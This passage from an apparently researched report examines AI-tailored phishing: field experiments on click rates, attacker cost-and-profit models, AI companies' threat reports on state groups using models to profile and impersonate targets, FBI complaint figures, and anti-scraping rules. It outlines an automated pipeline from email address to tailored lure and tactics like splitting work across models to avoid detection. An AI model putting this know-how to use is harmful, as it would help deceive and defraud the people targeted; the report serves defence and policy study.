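BIFOLD says that tailoring probably has a larger effect than the Braunschweig experiment found, because the staff knew about the exercise and had received security training, and the experiment used only simple models. These conditions probably lowered the click rates. A week before the first phishing email, every employee received a message that announced the training, linked to advice on spotting phishing, and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had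 warned them.

The warning may have raised the ratio between tailored and generic emails, making tailoring look more effective. Advice about phishing has traditionally concentrated on things like fake password resets, so a warning may have protected staff against the generic email more than against an invitation to a seminar.

Bypassing the spam filter had the opposite effect on the click rates. The university exempted the researchers' server from filtering, so their emails reached inboxes that a real attacker's might not have reached, although the university's filter caught almost none of them in a test. Heiding and colleagues' emails had to pass the ordinary filters of each volunteer's email service. But Heiding's team had already dropped or reworded control emails that didn't get through, so their 12% click rate is also for spam selected or reworded to get past filters.

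Czybik and colleagues used models that were weak even for their time. The largest had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and could run on a single graphics card. In a small side test with people who had agreed to it, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. Heiding and colleagues used some of the best models available in 2024, but models have improved a lot since then. Both experiments probably understate what an attacker could do with a current model, though neither shows by how much.

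Recruitment probably explains much of the difference between the 54% in Heiding and colleagues' experiment and the 10% in the Braunschweig one. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive targeted emails, so an unexpected message about their field may have looked like what they had been promised, while the Braunschweig staff were expecting phishing. The two rates reflect these situations more than the quality of the emails, and neither is a good forecast for an office where staff expect neither targeted emails nor phishing.

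For research on social media, the most important limitation is where the personal information came from. Czybik and colleagues used ordinary web pages and avoided sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, which are harder to copy automatically, so the profiles they built were mostly about people's jobs. Social-media posts might have added friends, hobbies and recent events, but a message about someone's hobby could look out of place in a work inbox. Heiding and colleagues' agent did read social media, but they didn't report separately on the emails that used it.

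### Trials with other kinds of personal data

In some trials, researchers have tailored emails using information that an employer already holds. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated phishing emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution and found that people were more likely to engage with emails that used personalised phrasing. A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, used demographic and job data to tailor emails to the staff of a professional services firm. These emails drew more clicks than generic ones from the firm's past exercises, and more people completed the requested action, but changes over time could account for part of the difference.

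The Utrecht study also found that emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual, perhaps because very personal messages made people suspicious. Similarly, Heiding and colleagues' expert email, tailored to a whole group, did as well as individually tailored ones. It seems that an attacker can get much of the benefit of tailoring from knowing where someone works and what people there are used to receiving. Limiting personal posts would do little to hide this information.

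Only one of these trials set out to build its emails from people's social-media accounts, and it was very small. For *Artificial Scams*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, Maroni built a system that started from an email address. It guessed the owner's name, looked for matching accounts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Facebook and X, chose a topic from what it found, and wrote an email with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 28 students who received these emails, 8 (29%) clicked. The trial also sent a generic phishing email to another 28 students. It reached 27 of them, and 1 clicked.

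Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but the groups differed in more than the email they received. The students who received tailored emails had volunteered through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, and had agreed to let the system process their data. The others came from a list supplied by the university's IT department and received their email about three weeks later. The volunteers may have been more curious than the others, or more suspicious, so the bias could have made the difference larger or smaller.

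Maroni's most useful results come from comparing students within the tailored group:

| What the email got right | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant topic | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Irrelevant or generic topic | 1 of 14 | 7% |
| Correct name | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| Wrong name | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The difference between topics is unlikely to be due to chance, though students whose accounts revealed a good topic may also have been more inclined to click. Five people are too few to support the thesis's conclusion that a correct name is essential. Even if names made no difference, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of the five clicked.

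The system often chose the wrong topic because it had found the wrong person. Maroni tested it on 200 people who list their accounts on personal websites. It found the right LinkedIn profile in 57% of cases, Instagram account in 35% and Facebook account in 12%. The topic it chose suited the accounts it had found in 85.5% of cases, but the actual person in only 50.5%.

Three students in the trial replied to their tailored emails, while nobody replied to the generic one. One said the email was phishing. Another pointed out that it had the wrong name, and seems to have assumed that the sender had contacted the wrong person. The third pointed out that they didn't have the interest mentioned in the email.

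## What personalisation costs an attacker

An attacker who wants money has to gain more from the average target than the attack costs, so clicks alone are not enough. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this condition as E{G} − C > 0. E{G} is the average gain across everyone attacked, including the many who ignore the message. C is the average cost, including finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

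### Why research was reserved for valuable targets

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to its cost. Generic phishing is scalable, but spear phishing wasn't, because someone had to read about each target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

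An attacker who researched targets by hand needed them to be worth more than average. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley added that their value also had to be visible and concentrated in a few people, or the attacker would waste most of the research. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable people as in the whole population (10,000 ÷ 20), and few public facts are that informative.

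Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write that attackers have had to choose between breadth and depth, and expect language models to let them have both. At this scale, if a model's errors ruin 10% of attempts, the attacker loses only about 10% of the takings. Carlini and colleagues expect less change for state-backed groups, which already have the resources to research their targets.

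### Measured costs

The published figures cover different parts of the work:

| Measurement | Cost per message | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, by hand | 7 minutes | 5 minutes of reading, 2 of writing | Finding addresses, inventing senders, sending |
| Czybik and colleagues, automated | 45 seconds of computer time, $0.03 | Web searches, a rented graphics card | Building the software, internet domains, sending |
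| Heiding and colleagues, by hand | 34 minutes | 23 minutes of research, 10 of writing | Domains, sending |
| Heiding and colleagues, automated | $0.04 | Model fees for research and writing | Building the software, domains |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | $0.002 to $0.004 | Model fees for writing | Copying posts, describing images, sending |

Czybik and colleagues spent about $20 on searches and estimated a graphics card cost of $100 for 4,010 emails. They describe the automated system as nearly nine times faster than a person, but this compares computer time with human time. The bigger saving is that the system runs unattended, and an attacker can rent more machines to finish sooner.

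Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues say that even GPT-4, their most expensive model, cost less than one cent per email, but their word counts and prices give about 1.2 cents. Failed attempts, which ranged from 6% with GPT-4 to 40% with Gemma, raise the cost of each usable email, but writing one still costs almost nothing.

The time a person needs is much less certain. Czybik and colleagues set a strict limit of seven minutes, while Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on only four targets and tried to collect as much as their software did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2023 IBM report in which a human team spent 16 hours on one phishing email and a model took five minutes. Estimates of how much time AI saves therefore depend heavily on which human baseline they use.

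A message that takes longer to prepare can still be worth sending if more people click. At the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $2.25 an hour, seven minutes of work cost 26 cents. At the Braunschweig click rates, each click costs about $1.08 for hand-written emails and 29 cents for automated ones. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, a click on a hand-written email costs nearly $17.

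### The economic model of Heiding and colleagues

Heiding and colleagues' claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns comes from a simple economic model:

Profit per target = m × p × q − w × t − C

| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Takings from a successful attack | $136 |
| p | Chance that the target clicks | 12% for generic emails, 54% for expert or automated ones |
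| q | Chance that a click becomes money | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% |
| w | Value of the attacker's time | $2.25 or $34.55 an hour |
| t | Time per target | 15 minutes for generic emails, 30 for expert ones, 1 for automated ones |
| C | Other costs per message | 1 cent by hand, 5 cents automated |

Building the software costs another $16,120 (260 hours at $62 an hour). The values of p come from the experiment on 101 volunteers, and m is an industry average for all kinds of phishing. The variable q is the least certain. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers.

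With the middle value of q and the global wage, an automated email earns $1.63 per target before the cost of the software, which is 2.7 times the $0.60 an expert's email earns. With the highest q, it earns only 1.2 times as much. Per hour of human work, the profit is $98 for automated emails and $1.20 for the expert's, a ratio of about 80 with the middle q, which falls to 36 with the highest. The paper doesn't show how it calculated its figure of 50, but the figure only makes sense as a ratio of profit per hour of human work.

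The comparison also counts 30 minutes of the expert's time for every target, although everyone in the experiment's expert group received the same email. Spread over 24 people, 30 minutes is 75 seconds each, which raises the expert's profit to about $1.68 per target, slightly more than the automated system's. Generic phishing loses money in most of the scenarios for a similar reason, since the calculation counts 15 minutes for each copy of a message, although sending another copy takes almost no time.

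The gain from automation is therefore small when one email suits every target. It is also small or negative in these conditions:

- **Small campaigns** don't recover the cost of the software. The break-even point is 2,832 targets with the highest q, 9,878 with the middle one and 45,860 with the lowest. Heiding and colleagues say that AI overtakes experts at around 5,000 targets, but at the global wage their own figures put this at between 15,000 and 16,000.
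- **Few clicks become money.** With the lowest q and US wages, even automated phishing loses money, because a minute of the attacker's time costs more than the average target brings in.
- **Fewer people click.** With the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig instead of 54%, the middle break-even point rises from 9,878 targets to about 66,000. With the lowest q, each message loses a fraction of a cent.

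### A worked example

An example shows why q matters. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 emails and keeps $500 from each theft. Click rates, which are close to the Braunschweig results, are 6% for a generic email, 10% for an automated tailored one and 24% for one tailored by hand. A generic email costs 1 cent and an automated tailored one 4 cents. One tailored by hand costs $1.41, mostly for seven minutes of work at $12 an hour. The $500, the wage and q are invented, and the example ignores the cost of building software.

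If q, the share of clicks that lead to a theft, is 1%, the automated emails get 100 clicks, which lead to one theft. The profit is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $500 − $40 = $460.

| Chance that a click becomes a loss (q) | Generic | Tailored, automated | Tailored by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 | $10 | −$1,290 |
| 1% | $290 | $460 | −$210 |
| 5% | $1,490 | $2,460 | $4,590 |

Each method is the most profitable in one row of the table. When clicks rarely lead to losses, tailoring a message isn't worth even three extra cents. Careful manual work is the most profitable when clicks often lead to losses, although 1,000 messages would take one person 117 hours.

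The size of the theft matters in the same way. With q at 1%, tailoring by hand beats generic phishing only if each theft brings in more than about $780, while automated tailoring beats it above $75. In this example, automation makes it profitable to research people whose accounts would yield a few hundred dollars. Tailoring by hand remains the best choice above about $980, so automation adds a middle group of victims without replacing the handmade attacks on valuable ones.

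Automation also lets attackers be less selective. A $500 theft covers the cost of about 355 manual messages at $1.41 each, or 12,500 automated ones at 4 cents each. If 1 person in 10,000 would be profitable, an attacker working by hand still needs a good way to choose targets, but one using automation can write to everyone.

The example assumes that q is the same for every kind of email, which may overstate the benefit of tailoring. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said they would click on tailored emails they doubted, and such people may stop when a site asks for their password.

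### Which defences change the return

Starting from a q of 1%, the table below shows the attacker's profit after several changes. The sizes of the changes are invented too.

| Change | Generic | Tailored, automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | $290 | $460 |
| Filters stop 90% of messages | $20 | $10 |
| Phishing-resistant logins cut q to 0.1% | $20 | $10 |
| Banks recover half of the stolen money | $140 | $210 |
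| Less public information cuts the tailored click rate to 6% | $290 | $260 |
| AI costs ten times as much | $290 | $190 |

Hiding personal information or making AI more expensive can remove only the advantage of tailoring, because the attacker can go back to generic phishing and still make $290. Filters, stronger logins and bank checks reduce the profit from both tailored and generic phishing. Limiting public information may still help an individual avoid a tailored attack by making them harder to research.

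Filtering emails with a language model could pay for itself, though not in every case. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3 to $9. If ten of those emails were phishing, the losses would be about $4 with the lowest q in their economic model and $17 with the middle one.

Herley suggests two less familiar measures. One is a small charge for each message, since any cost that rises with the number of targets makes an attack harder to scale. The other is decoys, such as fake bank accounts or people who reply to scams with no intention of paying, which waste the attacker's effort and make real victims harder to find.

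### Limits that the economic model leaves out

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues argue that when messages cost little to write, the main difficulty becomes delivering them. Heiding and colleagues allow one cent per message for replacing blocked domains, and Czybik and colleagues didn't have to get past a filter. If most messages never arrive, the attacker loses much more from the missed thefts than from the extra cents per message.

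The supply of fake accounts probably limits attackers less. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews research on the economics of cybercrime and concludes that accounts, web traffic and infrastructure are cheap and easy to expand, while ways of collecting money are scarce. In one study it cites, a few banks processed payments for the vast majority of purchases from spam advertisements.

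Stolen money is hard to keep because banks can reverse transfers. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why thieves need "money mules", people who receive stolen money and forward it by a method that nobody can reverse. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100. The bank then takes back the $9,000, leaving the mule $8,100 in debt.

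Florêncio and Herley quote a 2010 estimate from Cisco that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available money mule. They also list five thefts from US organisations, totalling about $5 million, of which banks blocked or recovered about $4 million. If mules are that scarce, extra clicks mostly give a thief more accounts to choose from. Doubling the clicks would then not double the takings, although the economic model of Heiding and colleagues assumes it would.

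This evidence is old and mostly concerns US bank accounts. It also applies better to stolen passwords than to fake invoices, where the victim authorises the payment. An attacker who sends a fake invoice still needs an account to receive the money, but the bank has less reason to suspect fraud.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), a more recent simulation study, suggests that low costs still help a scammer when mules are scarce. Its simulated scammer has 50 mule accounts and faces AI agents that pose as victims. Contacting up to eight times as many people a day only makes the scammer reach the same limits sooner. But cheaper conversations let the scammer process more victims and earn more before the mules run out. The result depends on a fixed supply of mules, which a real gang might be able to replace.

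Heiding and colleagues also leave out the risk of arrest. Florêncio and Herley describe prosecution for stealing passwords as extremely rare, so this risk may deter few attackers. But even a small chance of a severe penalty could outweigh modest profits. In the worked example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a conviction that costs the attacker $100,000 would reduce the expected profit by $100. If the risk were the same for both kinds of phishing, automated tailoring would still earn $170 more than generic emails.

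## Reports of real attacks

Attackers could clearly use AI to research their targets cheaply. The best evidence of whether they do comes from AI companies, which can see what attackers ask their models to do, while victims see only the messages they receive.

In some published cases, investigators saw an attacker use a model to study particular people. In others, they saw an attacker use one only to write or translate messages. In still others, nobody saw an attacker use AI, but someone suspects it because a message was polished and well targeted.

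### Attackers who used AI to study people

Nine of the best-documented cases come from reports by two companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models in late 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the names in the table are the companies' own labels.

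| Group | People studied | What the model did | Deceptive contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418, country unknown | Account holders linked to Ukraine and the defence sector | Looked for email addresses and login details | Phishing aimed at all of these accounts |
| Temp.HEX, China | Individuals, some in Pakistan | Compiled detailed information | Later campaign against similar people in Pakistan |
| APT42, Iran | People at chosen organisations | Found addresses, suggested a persona or pretext | No particular message described |
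| UNC2970, North Korea | Defence and cybersecurity staff | Summarised public information, job roles and salaries | Known for posing as recruiters, but no particular message described |
| GTG-20006, Russia | Government, military and diplomatic staff, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Gathered public information for phishing lists | Phishing, with mail stolen from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-14010, China | People in Syria who might have access to Uyghur army units | Profiled them from group chats | Attempts to recruit informants |
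| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | People in Iran | Profiled them and imitated an activist | Conversations in the activist's name |
| GTG-30004, Iran | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Added public information to an existing target list | None reported |
| GTG-54009, a surveillance company | Social-media users in Iran and the Gulf | Sorted them by location, politics and social group | None found |

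Google's strongest evidence linking a group's research to an attack is for UNC6418. Google saw the group search for particular accounts and then saw phishing aimed at all of them, but the group was looking for addresses and logins, not details of people's lives. APT42 came closer to what the experiments tested when it gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or situation that would get the person to respond. Google doesn't say who the target was or whether the approach worked.

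Anthropic worked mostly from what the attackers typed and uploaded, but sometimes also had outside evidence. Its account of GTG-54009, for example, matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which had obtained a leaked brochure for the company's surveillance product. But Anthropic can rarely see what happens after a message leaves Claude.

Three of the nine cases involved social-media posts or group chats. GTG-54009 most closely resembles the benchmarks described earlier. Its operators gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot.

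GTG-14010 went further, copying messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then using Claude to find people who seemed short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region that is home to most Uyghurs, because it could use this to pressure them. Claude then drafted recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they came in, which allowed an operator who spoke no Arabic to keep up the deception for several days. Of these nine cases, this is the clearest example of an attacker searching what people write for emotional weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone agreed to inform. The messages came from chat groups that the operators were monitoring, some of which may have been closed to strangers.

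GTG-14010 and the third case (the imitation of an Iranian activist, detailed below) both led to deceptive conversations, but the operators wanted informants and political influence, not passwords or money.

Anthropic also describes Chinese and Iranian units that used Claude to monitor dissidents. One of them analysed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts, but Anthropic doesn't connect that analysis to any deceptive message. OpenAI has reported similar activity and, according to IT Brew (2025), banned users who seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies and were using ChatGPT to profile particular targets. The models returned only public information, but that is enough for tailored phishing.

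### Attackers who used AI only to write

Many other reports describe models writing deceptive material but give no sign that the models studied the recipients. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes people who used ChatGPT to mass-produce CVs for fake job applicants, tailoring each CV to a job description rather than to its reader. The October edition mentions a group of Chinese-language accounts that wanted help with phishing and malware. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, gave the example of a scam network that generated its text messages with AI, and described such cases as "new tools to do the same old job", according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*.

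Some attackers tailor their material to a whole population. Anthropic describes one who used Claude to build fake login pages and malware aimed at people in Iran. The pages that delivered the malware were designed to attack only visitors with Iranian IP addresses, so the attacker needed to know only which country people were in.

Some of these attackers may have researched their targets elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If an attacker profiles a target with one company's model and translates the email with another's, the second company sees only the translation.

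### Where the personal details came from

Victims can rarely tell how an attacker researched them. In *Spear-phishing*, an October 2026 article for the UK consumer organisation Which?, Lipson describes an email from someone posing as an HR manager at an overseas university. The sender invited Lipson, who investigates scams for Which?, to give a paid guest lecture. The email accurately described Lipson's work on scams, consumer data and holding large organisations to account, and praised the clarity of the reporting. Lipson recognised the fraud before it did any harm.

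Lipson concludes that the fraudsters "almost certainly" used AI to build a profile and write the email. This is plausible, but nobody traced the email to a model, and the Braunschweig experiment showed that a person can research and write such an email by hand in minutes.

An attacker could have written the email using only public information about Lipson's work. Which? publishes a short biography saying that Lipson has investigated scams for nearly a decade, and Lipson's articles are also public. Lipson lists social media among the places where criminals find information, along with professional profiles, news articles and data breaches, but the attacker would not have needed personal posts to write this email.

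In the Iranian activist's case, the source is known because the operators gave it to Claude. They told the model to read roughly 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, copy the writing style, and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts through a clone of the account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an impostor. The operators analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people. They also sent a made-up news story to more than 30 contacts.

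Anthropic linked the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for media run by its political wing. Anthropic could not establish how much the group's leaders controlled the operation.

Here the posts helped the attackers imitate a sender, whereas most experiments have used posts to work out what would interest the recipient. The *Social Phishing* experiment showed how much a friend's name alone can achieve, and the Iranian operators could also imitate the friend's writing style. The friend's contacts could still have received one of these messages even if they had never posted anything themselves.

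In other cases the personal details came from stolen data. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It combined guest records from hotel systems with data from guests' devices to choose further targets, especially people connected with Ukraine. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published its own report on this method in July 2026. Anthropic (2025) described an attacker who used AI to profile victims from "stealer logs", data that malware has copied from infected computers.

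A victim can sometimes tell from the personal details in a phishing email where the attacker got them. A hotel booking or customer number probably came from stolen records, while a job title could have come from many sources.

Attackers can also steal such records without AI. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a breach at Odido, a Dutch telecoms company. The hacker phoned a customer-support agent, captured the agent's login with a phishing page, and stole the personal information of more than six million people. Dutch police later released a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's real voice, hoping that someone would recognise it. The security researcher Troy Hunt commented, "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." The call doesn't reveal how the hacker prepared for it, but the method didn't depend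 on AI. Anyone who obtains the stolen data could tailor messages to Odido's customers without reading their social-media posts.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The table shows the complaint types closest to phishing and impersonation. Business email compromise is fraud in which someone uses hacked accounts or deception to get a business to transfer money.

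| Type of complaint | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | 803 (0.4%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 (0.5%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 (0.8%) |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | 574 (1.2%) |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 (2.7%) |
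| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 22,364 (2.2%) |

The $216 million probably understates the harm from phishing. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so if a phishing email leads to a fraudulent transfer, the loss may be counted under business email compromise. The average reported loss was about $1,100 for phishing and $123,000 for business email compromise.

News reports that quote the FBI's $893 million total for AI-related losses could easily give a misleading impression of AI's role in phishing. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of that total, while phishing, business email compromise and government impersonation together account for about $48 million.

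The last column of the table counts complaints that contain any reference to AI, which the FBI labels "AI related", so it doesn't measure how often attackers used AI. The label could presumably apply to someone who lost money to a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI, even if a person wrote every message. It would also miss victims of tailored emails written by AI unless they suspected AI and said so. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Its breakdown by type also covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

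Even an accurate count of AI use wouldn't show how many messages AI had personalised. Attackers can use a model to translate a message they send unchanged to a million people, or they can personalise a message without AI by researching the recipient by hand. The FBI's phishing category combines emails, texts and phone calls and doesn't separate generic from spear phishing. A complaint usually concerns one person's copy of a message, so an analyst may be unable to tell whether thousands of others received the same text.

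Trends in phishing complaints don't help much either. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) reports that complaints fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024 and then barely changed in 2025. But complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 23,252 in 2024 to 48,064 in 2025, and their reported losses rose from $20 million to $77 million. Better-written phishing could have contributed to the rise, but so could a change in who reports it or who gives their age. The FBI's tables for this age group have no AI-related figures for 2023 or 2024 to compare with.

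Lipson writes that phishing is increasing in the UK and that AI is a major factor. The government survey that Lipson cites found that more than a third of companies and a quarter of charities had experienced phishing. These figures don't show how the attackers wrote their messages or chose their targets.

### How common AI research on targets is

Groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia have used AI to study people they wanted to deceive or spy on, and at least two of the nine operations in the table used posts or chats in live deceptions. These reports establish a minimum number of cases but not a rate, because there is no count of all the attacks in which someone might have used AI this way.

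The cases are unrepresentative because the companies chose which ones to publish. Anthropic says that it chose notable and novel examples, not typical ones. It also carried out a broader analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts made malware and other attack tools, which was the most common use. Technical work therefore seems to be the most common misuse of Claude, although attackers whose requests look like ordinary research or translation may be harder to catch.

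AI companies also miss attackers who run models on their own computers, as the Braunschweig researchers did. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system itself uses a model on the agency's own equipment to write reports on phone users, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. A criminal gang could write phishing emails the same way, leaving no record at an AI company.

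Google has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services, and it publishes its threat reports on its cloud business's website. In February 2026 it described language models as essential tools for government-backed attackers, but said it had seen no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* was describing a move towards industrial-scale use. The individual cases deserve more weight than these summaries, although Google does not give the number of victims for the four Gemini cases in the table.

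None of the nine cases involves a gang researching ordinary people to steal their money, although the cost estimates suggest automation should help such gangs the most. Criminals may be slower to adopt these methods than the estimates imply, or they may do well enough with generic messages and stolen data. They may also be using these methods unnoticed, since a company has more reason to investigate a foreign intelligence service than someone who steals a few hundred dollars at a time.

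AI companies could gather better evidence by starting with phishing emails instead of banned accounts. Google was able to link UNC6418's research to its attack because Google had records of both. If they checked a random sample of reported phishing emails against their own records in this way, AI companies could at least estimate how often their models had helped to research the recipient.

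## Limiting what posts reveal

An attacker has to collect a person's posts before a model can read them. Platforms can make this harder by limiting who can see a profile and how fast anyone can copy it. Users can show their posts to fewer people, delete them, or word them to reveal less. Researchers have tested how some of these steps affect what a model can infer, which is easier to measure than how they affect the number of people who fall for an attack.

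### Platform controls

A private account shows its posts only to people the owner has approved, and making accounts private by default protects people who never open their settings. Privacy settings hid most of the profiles that Huber and colleagues' bot found. By contrast, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found public accounts through Meta's CrowdTangle tool, then opened the posts they wanted with an automated browser. The owner of a private account may still approve a stranger with a convincing fake profile.

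Hiding contact lists removes the information that the *Social Phishing* experiment depended on, but frequent comments also point to close friends if they stay visible.

A login wall shows profiles only to people with an account, so the platform can monitor and block accounts. Czybik and colleagues left out LinkedIn and Facebook because copying from those sites would have cost more and carried a greater risk of detection. This suggests that login walls deter attackers who want cheap material on thousands of people, though an attacker with fewer targets might accept the cost.

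Rate limits cap how many pages an account can open in a given time. They slowed Seymour and Tully's program, but they hinder bulk copying much more than phishing. Suppose a platform lets each account open 500 posts a day. Copying 100 million posts would take one account 200,000 days. An attacker who wants 15 posts from each of 300 employees needs only 4,500, which would take one account nine days.

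Platforms also try to detect scraping and block the accounts responsible. The most specific figures come from LinkedIn's October 2025 complaint against two software companies, ProAPIs and Netswift, and their chief executive, described in *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026). LinkedIn alleged that the companies created hundreds or even thousands of fake accounts a day. It said it routinely blocked these accounts within hours, but that the companies could still copy hundreds of profiles in that time. If 1,000 accounts a day each copied 300 profiles before being blocked, the companies would copy 300,000 profiles a day.

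These are LinkedIn's own claims, and ProAPIs says it doesn't offer tools to scrape LinkedIn. Other platforms have given regulators even less to check. The *Concluding Statement on Data Scraping* (2024), published by Switzerland's data-protection commissioner (FDPIC), reports that social media companies generally said they had already adopted many of the measures regulators wanted. It gives no figures for how much scraping those measures stopped.

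There is good reason to want independent figures rather than take a platform's account of its own safeguards on trust. In a case that wasn't about scraping, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy and other subjects, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a judge has since ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over false statements about its privacy practices.

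### Legal duties

In August 2023 the UK's data-protection regulator and 11 counterparts issued a joint statement on scraping, which the law firm Ropes & Gray summarises. According to Wiggin's *Unlawful data scraping by social media companies*, one of the statement's main points was that publicly accessible personal information is still subject to data-protection law in most jurisdictions.

The regulators sent the statement to the owners of the largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and X. After talks with several of them, the regulators issued a second statement in October 2024, which calls for a combination of safeguards that companies should review regularly as scraping methods improve. The duty covers every company that hosts public personal information. Fox Rothschild's *Web Scraping* notes that companies without adequate safeguards could face enforcement.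 The FDPIC acknowledges that platforms struggle to tell scrapers from authorised users.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires scrapers to have a legal basis for copying personal data and platforms to design their services to protect it. In November 2022, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million for failing in that design duty and ordered it to make changes, after data on up to 533 million Facebook users appeared online. Scrapers had exploited tools meant to help people find their friends.

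US law depends more on how the scraper accessed the data. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copying pages anyone can open probably doesn't break the main federal anti-hacking law. A lower court later found that the scraping company in that case, hiQ Labs, had still broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Platforms therefore have a stronger case against scrapers who log in, especially through fake accounts.

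In September 2026, a California federal judge finalised an agreement ending LinkedIn's suit against ProAPIs. Under the permanent order, the defendant companies must stop scraping LinkedIn, stop selling the data and delete what they copied. The accusations concerned millions of profiles, according to Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations*.

Orders like this work against a business with a name, an address and customers, but a criminal gang can ignore them. An order may still deprive the gang of a convenient supplier. Smalley's article doesn't connect the copied profiles to any phishing, so the order's effect on attackers is unknown.

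### Access for researchers, journalists and the public

Barriers to scraping also keep out people with good reasons to collect posts. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes an appeal by X, formerly Twitter, against two nonprofits that had scraped posts to study hate speech. One judge questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Even so, a small organisation may hesitate to study a company that could sue it.

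CrowdTangle's closure affected many more people. Journalists and researchers used the tool to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta shut it down in August 2024 despite their protests. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had used it the month before, so the closure also removed a source of data for research on AI-personalised phishing.

The regulators' 2024 statement allows for scraping that serves commercial or socially beneficial purposes, if it is lawful and done under strict contractual terms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data. Vetting seems a better compromise than open access or a total ban, but it suits universities more than freelance journalists and gives platforms some influence over who studies them.

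Czybik and colleagues point out that universities and other public bodies can't remove staff names, roles and email addresses without becoming less transparent and harder to deal with. They recommend cutting unnecessary personal details instead.

### What users can change

The gardener who posted about Elm Road, Priya and the summer show could have written, "Third Sunday running at the garden. My back is killing me but the tomatoes made it!" This version leaves out the location, the sister's name and the coming event but keeps the joke. Any post about gardening would still reveal the hobby.

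The usual advice to users reduces different kinds of clue:

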